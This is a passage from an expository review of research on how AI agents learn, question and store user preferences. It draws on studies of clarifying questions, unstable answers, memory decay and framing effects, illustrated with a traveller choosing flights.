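CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. The table doesn't show how much of CLIPR's lead over GATE came from writing rules, because CLIPR also had more information. It was given sample requests before it asked anything and was told afterwards which of its decisions were wrong, whereas GATE relied on its interview. The users were simulated, each with a fixed set of preferences.

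In a study with 30 real people, CLIPR matched their preferences in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In unfamiliar situations, the two were nearly equal, at 87.3% and 85.3%. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately. The rules also often worked with a different language model, so the traveller might be able to change agents without another interview.

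However, CLIPR can lose information when it writes rules. In one conversation, a user asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but CLIPR recorded this as a rule to avoid it after lunch. CLIPR also assumes that preferences don't change. If the traveller gets a raise and starts to prefer shorter flights, a rule that reflects her new preference would do badly on her recent decisions, so CLIPR's check could reject it.

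### Training a model to ask

Researchers have proposed many ways to make language models ask clarifying questions, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that models still rarely ask them in practice. Models can also ask too many questions. On the benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which subtracts points for unnecessary questions, the model K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user meant but still got a strongly negative score because of these deductions.

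Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about things that people had left out. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs. For each one, a language model split the description into separate details, such as the colour of a car, hid up to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen then questioned a simulated user, who knew the full description but answered only what Qwen asked. Finally, Qwen wrote its own description of the image, and its reward was

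(hidden details in the final description) / (all hidden details).

Qwen had 32 conversations about each request, and the training reinforced the ones that scored above the average for that request. This comparison reduces the credit for easily guessed details, because most of the 32 conversations will include them. The method is meant to increase the value of information without requiring anyone to calculate the value of each question.

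With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised the share of details that Qwen recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When Qwen couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the gain came from better questioning rather than better guessing. When Qwen could choose when to stop, it usually asked too few questions and recovered fewer details. A second version, trained with simulated users who could lose patience, did no better than the first with impatient users.

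They then tested the first version with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the model's questions as they liked, up to 15:

| Average per image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 s | 440 s |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

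The trained model asked fewer but longer questions, got longer answers, and produced more accurate images in less time. The study didn't measure how tiring people found this. The similarity scores come from comparing numerical representations of the images, so it is hard to know whether people would notice a gain of 0.016.

The participants wrote prompts with a median length of 74 words while looking at the photograph, yet the questions still brought out useful details they had missed. The traveller has no picture of her ideal trip to consult, so she would probably miss more, and she would find the questions harder to answer.

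### Comparing choices with instructions

In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, Claude predicted people's later choices slightly better from their earlier choices (74%) than from their written instructions (71%). The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question per person over 13 questions.

The subjects had good reason to write their instructions carefully, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that Claude picked using them. They could also look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. They didn't know that Ellis and Huang would use their later choices to score Claude, so they had no reason to make those choices fit what they had written.

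The questions were of three types. In the easy ones, one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payout. The hard ones had closer averages and usually more possible outcomes. The rest tested for the reversals that violate the independence axiom.

| Type of question | Questions | Correct from choices | Correct from instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Hard | 5 | 69% | 66% |
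| Reversal tests | 6 | 70% | 66% |

Claude needed only two of the 13 earlier choices to match the instructions, provided both were answers to hard questions or both were answers to reversal tests. Two answers to easy questions gave an accuracy of only 68%. Nearly everyone answers the easy questions the same way, so they show little about a particular person. Similarly, an agent would learn more from seeing the traveller choose between flights A and B than from seeing her turn down a slower, more expensive flight.

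The instructions Claude wrote from the same choices did about as well as the choices themselves. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own instructions. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" more often, while the subjects more often wrote "highest" and "chance". Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, which was only 71% accurate with its own instructions but 74% accurate with Claude's.

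Written instructions can't replace a principal's past choices if the agent needs to see those choices to write good instructions. The instructions may still be useful, because the principal can read and correct them.

The results differed widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two were equally good for the rest. Among people who showed no reversals, instructions and choices did not differ significantly. Each additional reversal lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

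The subjects also decided which source Claude should use when it acted for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the source that predicted their choices better, which was not significantly different from guessing. Most picked the source they expected to predict at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. So asking the traveller whether her instructions or her booking history describes her better may not help much. The agent could instead test both on a few recent bookings it hasn't used yet.

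These results may not carry over to flights. The later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones, and one or two were identical except for larger prizes. If the traveller's history consists of weekend trips, it may be a poor guide to a 30-hour journey. Her instructions can also include facts that no past booking contains, such as "I have to be at a wedding on Saturday". But she has to think of a flight's attributes herself, which would make her instructions worse.

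### Why choices alone don't determine preferences

Even if the agent had every booking the traveller had ever made, it couldn't work out her preferences without assuming something about her mistakes. Suppose she buys A instead of B. She may have noticed that B saves seven hours and decided they weren't worth $400. Or she may value her time at $80 an hour but underestimate how much time B saves because she doesn't read the itineraries carefully.

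Let v be the value of an hour to her, and β the share of the time saving that she takes in. She buys B only if

7 × β × v > 400.

The left side is $373 whether v is $80 and β is 2/3 or v is $53.33 and β is 1, so she buys A in both cases. Only β × v affects the choice, so travellers with these two sets of values would make the same decision about any pair of flights, and more bookings of this kind wouldn't distinguish them.

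The difference still matters to the agent, which can read an itinerary correctly. It should buy B for the careless traveller, who would be $160 better off, and A for the careful one, who would lose $27 if it bought B. If the agent copied the careless traveller's choice, it would repeat her mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. If π is what she would do in every possible situation, then an explanation of her behaviour is any pair for which

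p(R) = π.

For any R, some planner makes this true, because one can always choose a planner that ignores R and produces π. Observing her for longer doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the agent knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and show that it doesn't solve the problem. At least three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

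- She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite, and always does the worst thing she can.
- She wants nothing, and acts from habit.

Each of these explanations takes little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which mistakes she makes, when, and how large they are. Any realistic explanation also has an almost equally simple counterpart in which both her preferences and her way of pursuing them are reversed.

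The result holds only for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short to write, though most ordinary languages are like this. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

They give a less artificial example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that she has the better cards. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and think that he has the better cards because he seems confident. Her preferences in the two cases are exactly opposite, but she makes the same move.

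People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree about what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An agent needs such assumptions too. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person picks the better option more often than not and makes errors at random. This rules out the traveller who always does the worst thing she can. But if a person repeatedly makes the same mistake, the model will treat it as a strong preference.

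Other methods model specific mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows for false beliefs and a tendency to overweight immediate rewards. It estimates these together with the person's preferences, but finds that a few actions often fit more than one explanation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out mathematically which errors in a model of behaviour are harmless. It concludes that removing all ambiguity about preferences is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

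The theorem also applies when an agent asks the traveller what she prefers, because her answers are behaviour too. An agent that believes her assumes that she usually means what she says. This assumption is reasonable, but no amount of observation could prove it.

### One ticket, several explanations

An agent can also misread a purchase when the traveller has made no mistake at all. Suppose she really does value an hour at $80, and the agent finds in her history that she bought A when B and C were also on sale. What this shows about the value of her time depends on the circumstances:

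| Circumstances | What the purchase shows |
|---|---|
| She paid for herself and saw all three flights | An hour is worth less than $57 to her |
| The ticket was a gift for her nephew | What she thought was right for him, at a price she was willing to pay |
| Her employer paid, but only for fares up to $1,000 | Almost nothing, because A was the only flight she could claim |
| The website hid B on its second page | An hour is worth less than $100 to her |

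Only the first row conflicts with her true value of $80. If the agent makes the assumption in that row, it will book A for her next time, and she will be $160 worse off than with B. An employer can also distort the record in the other direction. If her employer had paid for any fare, she might have bought C, and the agent would have concluded that an hour was worth at least $200 to her.

The agent can allow for these possibilities without knowing which is true. Suppose it thinks an hour is equally likely to be worth $40 or $80 to her, and that there is a 30% chance that the website hid B. At $40 she would buy A in any case. At $80 she would buy A only if she didn't see B. After she buys A, the probability of $40 is

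0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.77.

An agent that ignored the hidden page would be certain of $40. Three such purchases would raise the probability to 97% if the website hid B at random each time, but would leave it at 77% if the website always hid flights like B.

With a 77% chance that A is the better choice for her, the agent should still book A. There is a 23% chance that this costs her $160, an expected loss of $37. Booking B has a 77% chance of costing her $120, an expected loss of $92. But a question that settled the matter would be worth up to $37, and the agent could ask whether she had seen B. It could avoid some of these problems by saving a record of who travelled, who paid, and which flights were on the screen along with each purchase.

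### Combining the sources

Robotics researchers have found that words and actions often contain different information. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to learn which features of a task matter to a person and demonstrations to learn how to trade them off. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives the example "Stay away from my laptop", which specifies what the robot should pay attention to but not how far away to stay. A demonstration can show the distance, but the robot might not infer that the laptop was the reason for the detour.

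An agent could combine instructions and past choices in the same way for flights. If the traveller writes that she hates layovers, the agent learns to count layovers separately from time in the air. It can then estimate from her bookings how much she pays to avoid them.

The standard way to combine the evidence is Bayes' rule, which *QuickLAP* (2025) uses to learn from physical corrections and spoken comments. If u is her utility function, then

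P(u | words, choices) ∝ P(u) × P(words | u) × P(choices | u).

This treats her instructions and her choices as independent evidence, so it would count the same evidence twice if she had written the instructions by looking through her old bookings.

Suppose that, after buying A, the traveller tells the agent that she can't stand long trips. If she is three times as likely to say this when an hour is worth $80 to her as when it is worth $40, the probability that it is worth $40 falls from 77% to 53%. The agent should now book B, with an expected loss of $63. A question that revealed which value is correct would be worth up to $63, compared with $37 before her comment. The comment improved the agent's decision, but it also made asking more worthwhile because it conflicted with her purchase.

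Ellis and Huang's figures suggest that a good time to ask people about their preferences is when their past choices and their instructions lead to different predictions. Claude's predictions from the two sources disagreed 25% of the time. The subjects had only two options, so exactly one prediction was right in each disagreement. Predictions from choices were three points more accurate overall, so they must have been right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements, only slightly better than a coin flip. When the two predictions agreed, they were right about 80% of the time.

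Language models currently settle such conflicts differently. Given both sources, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang think this gap reflects differences in how the companies train their models. The traveller could get a different flight from the same information just by switching models, and she is unlikely to know that the models differ in this way.

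Which source the agent should trust depends on what the conflict is about. A request for the fastest flight this time should override years of cheap bookings, because the traveller may know something about this trip that the agent doesn't. Firm limits she states, such as an airline she refuses to fly with, should also override past bookings. Her past choices are better evidence of how much she would pay to save an hour, provided she was spending her own money and saw the alternatives. A vague instruction like "I care about comfort" shouldn't outweigh several such choices.

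Conflicts between a user's instructions and her past choices are hardest to resolve when she may want to change her behavior. If she has booked four overnight flights and then writes "no more overnight flights", the bookings could show that she cares more about price than she admits, or they could be why she wrote the instruction. Ellis and Huang point out that when people give in to immediate temptation, or describe themselves as they would like to appear, it may be unclear which source reflects their true preferences. The agent should then follow the instruction, because it is her most recent decision about how the agent should act. But if an overnight flight is $600 cheaper, the agent should tell her before it buys a nonrefundable ticket on another flight.

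## Answers that change when the question is repeated

On Monday the agent asks the traveller whether she would rather have flight A or flight B, and she picks B. On Thursday it asks again, with the same fares and times, and she picks A. There are at least four possible explanations:

- She made a random error, such as misreading a fare.
- She has no preference between the two, and answered only because the agent asked.
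- She was in a passing state. Perhaps she had spent Monday on a delayed train and would have paid almost anything for a faster journey.
- She changed her mind. Her rent went up on Wednesday, and she now wants to save money.

In the first case the agent should ignore the odd answer, and in the last it should replace the old one. Two answers can't show which case it is, but a longer series gives some evidence:

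| Cause | Pattern over many askings | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Mostly one flight, with scattered exceptions | She corrects the exception when she sees it |
| No preference | Close to an even split | She says "no preference" if the agent offers that option |
| Passing state | The same answer within a day, different answers on different days | Her answers to other questions shift on the same days |
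| Change of mind | One flight up to some date, the other flight after it | She can give a reason, and related preferences change too |

### How often answers change

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Every session included the same six pairs of patients among dozens of new ones. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

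When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants made the same choice at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual choice around 10–18% of the time, according to the paper's summary, although the averages for individual pairs were between 10% and 14%. People varied widely. On one controversial pair, 20 people made the same choice every time, while nine made their usual choice less than 70% of the time. (Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would appear to have a "usual" choice about 59% of the time, because one side normally comes up more often.)

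Carelessness probably explains little of this. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. Their answers were less stable when their other choices implied that they saw the two patients as nearly equal, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. These are only correlations, so they don't rule out moods or real changes of mind.

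Boerstler and colleagues point out that an agent learns most from questions that are close calls, where people are also most likely to change their answers.

### What repetition can fix

Suppose each of the traveller's answers is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If her answers differ 15% of the time, e is about 0.08. The agent can ask three times and go with the majority, which is wrong only if at least two of the answers are:

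3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.02.

Asking three times therefore cuts the error from about 8% to about 2%.

The kidney studies need a different calculation because they counted how often a person departed from their usual answer, rather than how often two answers to the same question differed. If the usual answer is right, a 15% departure rate means that e is 0.15, and the majority of three answers is wrong 6% of the time. If booking the wrong flight would cost the traveller $160, the expected loss is $24 with one answer and about $10 with a majority of three. The agent needs the third answer only when the first two disagree, which happens about a quarter of the time.

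All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the traveller has firm preferences on 70% of questions and always reports them correctly, but has no preference on the other 30% and answers those at random. Her answers would again differ 15% of the time. But the majority of three random answers is also random, so the agent would record confident entries for questions on which she has no preference. Asking three times can't distinguish missing preferences from independent errors, because all three answers would agree on 77.5% of questions in either case. Asking four times can, because the answers would split two–two on about 3% of questions if the errors were independent and about 11% if preferences were missing.

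Taking the majority of three answers doesn't correct for mood if the agent asks the question all three times in one sitting. Suppose a traveller is exhausted on 8% of evenings and answers differently then. Asking three times on one of those evenings produces the same misleading answer each time, so the error rate stays at 8%. Asking on three unrelated days would reduce it to about 2%.

When a user has really changed her mind, her latest answer is a better guide to what she wants than the majority of her answers. If she said "B" twice before her rent went up and now prefers A, an agent that follows the majority would keep buying B until she had said "A" three times.

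### Changing answers as training data

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger kidney study to find out how changing answers affect models trained on them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared twice in every session. Participants changed their answers to these six pairs around 6–20% of the time, and did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. The 6–20% figure is a share of answers, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

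The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models tended to agree. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it suggests that some preferences shifted gradually over time as well as fluctuating randomly.

Keswani and colleagues then compared the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both in the less stable half with the 147 whose answers and fitted models were both in the more stable half. (A median split always produces a less stable half, so the figure of 153 doesn't measure how common instability is.) Models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the less stable people, depending on the type of model. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict a random answer. But for the less stable people, errors also grew as more questions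 passed since training, which constant random noise wouldn't cause. This growth was significant in three of four tests.

It is harder to say whether a model should follow such changes. Many participants with stable answers relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Their later answers are a better guide than their earlier ones if they had worked out what mattered to them, but a worse one if they were tired and had stopped reading everything. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that developers need to learn people's reasons. If the traveller stops paying attention to layovers after ten comparisons, the agent can ask her why.

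### Answers with no preference behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues had little correlation. John Zaller later argued that people hold a mixture of considerations on a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They distinguish four types of response:

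- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording.
- A *measurement artifact* reflects a problem with the task, such as a misunderstood scale.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the person values, even if it isn't fully settled.

Four proposed tests check whether a person's answers are consistent: asking the question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing the person's answers to different questions about the same value. Someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something unusual would pass all four.

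Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, where one person gave the identical reply scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference, relying on their own view of whether a reply gave people anything to have a preference about. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

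In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers used these ratings to simulate panels of five raters, with the majority deciding whether a request counted as harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others tended to make the labels stricter.

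This result is weaker evidence about repeated questions than it may seem, because the raters never scored the same request twice. A rater counted as inconsistent if her scores for different requests on one theme varied a lot compared with random selections of her own scores. A rater who thought one privacy request was dangerous and another harmless could therefore look inconsistent when she was only distinguishing between them. According to an appendix, removing the *more* consistent raters also changed the labels of 11 requests, compared with 17 when the less consistent raters were removed. Some labels were probably so close that almost any selection of raters could have changed them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models.

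### Weak preferences and good reasons to be undecided

An answer that changes can still contain information. If the traveller picks B three times out of four, she has a weak preference for B, which the Bradley–Terry model can use. Throwing away her inconsistent answers would make that preference look much stronger than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for people who weigh real considerations differently on different occasions. But they object that a model of random choice can't distinguish these people from those who have no preference or who respond to irrelevant details such as the order of the options.

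The agent can partly distinguish them by changing the flights. Under the weights fitted earlier, the traveller picks B over A 73% of the time. If A became $200 cheaper, that should fall to 44%. If it doesn't fall at all, she probably isn't weighing the fares.

Filtering out inconsistent people can also exclude those who are undecided for good reason. In the data from Keswani and colleagues, people gave less stable answers if their choices depended on more features of the patients and, to a smaller extent, if they took longer to decide. A consistency filter would therefore be more likely to exclude someone who tries to weigh everything than someone who always picks the patient with the most years to gain.

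An agent with only one principal can't filter her out, but it can make a similar mistake by discarding the answers she wavers on. If she is firm about price but torn about layovers, the agent would then record that she cares only about price. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering people an "unsure" option and not penalising them for using it. The agent could record "unsure", or a range of possible values, instead of her latest answer.

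### Storing answers that may go out of date

For rating projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the questions, with at least 20 other questions between the original and the repeat, and preferably in a different session. They estimate that it takes 15 to 20 repeats to measure one person's consistency. The traveller won't answer that many repeated questions to book a flight. The agent should save its repeats for answers that decide an expensive or nonrefundable purchase, and ask them on a different day if there is time.

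It should also store more than the answer itself. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built a memory system that saves each preference with its scope, its expected duration, its source and a level of confidence. The confidence then fades until something confirms the preference again. Apart from an adjustment that the system learns, the formula is

confidence after t days = starting confidence × e^(−γt),

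with a different γ for each of three kinds of entry. For the traveller, these might be:

| Kind of entry | Example | γ | Time to lose half its confidence | Confidence left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | "I can't sleep on planes" | 0.01 | 69 days | 74% |
| Contextual | "Keep costs down on this project" | 0.1 | 7 days | 5% |
| Transient | "I need to get home tonight" | 0.5 | 1.4 days | Almost none |

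CAPTURE doesn't let a single remark overwrite a stable entry. It can also narrow an entry instead of replacing it. If the traveller asks for the cheapest flight for her holiday, the agent can apply that preference only to holidays and keep her figure of $80 an hour for business trips. When the system is too unsure how to handle a remark, it asks the user, at most about once every 12 interactions.

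In simulated conversations, CAPTURE followed 83.5% of real changes in preference. It wrongly updated its memory after 8.9% of remarks that didn't reflect a real change, such as sarcasm or typing errors. A simpler memory that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of the real changes but wrongly updated after 41.2% of the other remarks.

The fading rates would need adjusting for travel. Hossain and colleagues chose their rates by testing different values on simulated conversations. At those rates, if someone takes a long flight every six months, even her stable entries would drop to 16% of their original confidence between trips. The agent should therefore check low-confidence entries rather than delete them.

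Recording the scope of a preference matters because models use stored preferences where they don't apply. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as thrift or impatience, then set them professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories made all eight models choose worse tool settings, at rates of 38–83%, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. Filtering memories for relevance did not fully solve the problem.

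### Noticing that an entry is out of date

Time alone is a poor guide to when preferences change. The traveller might want the same things for years and then change several of them when she has a baby. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants repeatedly described a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The paper gives no comparable figure for periods without an event, so some of these changes may be the ordinary instability that the kidney studies found.

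*HorizonBench* also tests whether models notice such changes. *BeliefShift* (2026) points out that earlier memory benchmarks measured whether an agent remembers what a user said, but not whether it understands that the user's views may have changed since. In *HorizonBench*, simulated users talk to an assistant for six months. One user likes philosophical discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice without saying so. The model has to pick the reply she would now like best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

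The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time on questions the researchers selected for difficulty. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. They were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't. So the models leaned towards outdated preferences, but most of their errors had other causes.

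Searching the history for relevant passages made the results worse. These searches look for text that resembles the question, and a conversation about a new job may not mention styles of advice. Even with only the relevant conversations, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27% and 58% on a sample of 200 questions. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points.

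A model can also find the new information and still fail to use it. In one scenario from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions having broken a leg. The model must then say whether the user still cycles to work, respond to a request for a bicycle maintenance plan that assumes the user does, and plan a commute when the request mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted the outdated assumption in a request.

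Keeping a summary of a user's preferences up to date may help when those preferences change. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user whose taste in food changes. An agent that rewrote its summary and crossed out old entries, such as spicy food and pork, scored 0.18 higher on the benchmark's reward measure than one that searched stored memories. This is only an illustration because it covers a single user.

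The *HorizonBench* result suggests a more direct remedy: getting the user to state the change. If the traveller mentions a new job, or if the $80 entry is a year old, the agent could ask, "You used to pay about $80 to save an hour. Is that still right?" She can answer in a few seconds, but quoting the old figure may pull her answer towards it. Before buying an expensive nonrefundable ticket, the agent should instead show her flights A and B again and ask her to choose.

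## How questions and explanations shape the answers

Asking the traveller the same question several times can average out her random mistakes, but it can't remove an error that the question itself causes. Wording that nudges her towards flight A on Monday will probably do the same on Thursday. Her answers will then look consistent, so the agent will be confident in a preference that its question helped create.

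### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed that people can rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked. The experiment gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both pay about $3.95 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

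Students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random slips can't produce such a lopsided pattern. Indifference doesn't explain it either, since students who reversed had rated their preferences as strongly as those who didn't.

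Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it, usually by too little. For the safer bet, the starting price of $4 is already about right. For the riskier one, a student who starts at $16 needs to come down by about $12 but tends to stop too soon. On average, the students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above their average payout and the safer bets 7 cents below it. When people choose between two bets, they have no dollar figure to start from, so they pay more attention to the chances of winning.

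In a smaller experiment with real payouts, 14 students went through the bets three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. The experimenter then tried to talk 11 students out of their inconsistent answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only when he showed them how he could keep taking their points by trading the two bets back and forth. The last two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

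Preference reversals also occur outside gambles. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% picked that programme. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic attributes this to a *prominence effect*, in which the most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they adjust a number until two options match.

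The agent can estimate the traveller's value of an hour in either way. Suppose it raises A's fare until she is indifferent between A and C, which implies $80 an hour. If price is the attribute she cares about most, her choices between complete flights might put more weight on price and imply only $50 an hour. The agent would then book B using the first figure and A using the second. Slovic also reviews evidence that people give more weight to dollar amounts when they have to answer in dollars, which could instead lower the first figure. The agent can't assume that either method gives the true value.

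### Frames and starting points

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment that kept the question format the same and changed only how the options were described. They told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

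The two groups had the same options, yet 72% of the first group took the certain outcome and 78% of the second group took the gamble. In Kahneman and Tversky's (1984) terms, the first group was mostly *risk averse*, preferring a sure outcome to a gamble that was at least as good on average, and the second was mostly *risk seeking*.

The same effect can occur with the standby ticket, which gives the traveller either B or C. The agent could describe it as a 70% chance of getting the flight she likes best, or as a 30% chance of getting the one she likes least. If she is indifferent between standby and a seat on A under the first description, she may well prefer A under the second. Her utility for A would then depend on which description the agent used.

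A number mentioned beforehand can also anchor people's answers, even when it is plainly irrelevant. In an experiment Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would pay that much for various products, then named the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Nearly all of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so their relative values were sensible even though the overall level depended on an arbitrary number.

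An agent that only checks whether the traveller's answers fit together would therefore miss this problem. If it opens with "Would you pay $300 to save seven hours?", she might settle on $350 and get flight A. If it opens with $800, she might settle on $600 and get flight B. In either case, her later answers could be consistent about which journeys are worth more.

### Preferences formed while answering

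Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, using whatever method the question suggests, rather than recalling existing ones. He quotes earlier work he co-authored that compares the designers of a good survey to architects rather than archaeologists. They should help people build a value they can defend, because people may not already have one.

He applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Many everyday preferences are much more stable. Someone who buys the same coffee each morning doesn't have to work out again whether she likes it. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect people to have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better. In the kidney studies, people almost never changed their answers on the easy pairs.

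Experience can remove reversals too. Two teams of economists eventually eliminated them in experimental markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and were penalized heavily for inconsistency. But some familiarity with the subject isn't enough. When Lichtenstein and Slovic ran their experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the people who chose the safer bet in one typical pair still put a higher price on the riskier one. The market results also don't show that people had a settled preference all along, since people may have formed one while repeating the task.

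A weekly commuter has probably learned what an hour is worth to her on her usual route. Someone who flies from Melbourne to Washington once every few years has had little chance to learn this for that trip, so her answers will be easier to influence.

### How the influence reaches an agent's record

An agent can introduce these errors without anyone intending it to:

| What the agent does | Example | Possible effect on the record |
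|---|---|---|
| Orders the options | It always lists the cheapest flight first | She picks the first acceptable flight, and the agent infers that she cares mostly about price |
| Sets a default | "I'll book A unless you object" | Her silence counts as a choice of A |
| Suggests a price | "Would you pay $300 to save seven hours?" | Her own figure stays close to $300 |
| Asks a leading follow-up | "What worries you about a 30-hour trip?" | She lists the drawbacks of A but not those of B |
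| Summarises for approval | "So comfort matters most to you?" | She agrees to something she never said |

The ranges and subdivisions of attributes, which distort weights, can do the same through the examples an agent picks.

Recent experiments have measured some of these effects with chatbots. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions before making its recommendations. Each task came with three firm requirements, and two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of them. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it installed within one week.

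People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, while the other group accepted 46%. They also accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged, 52% compared with 39%.

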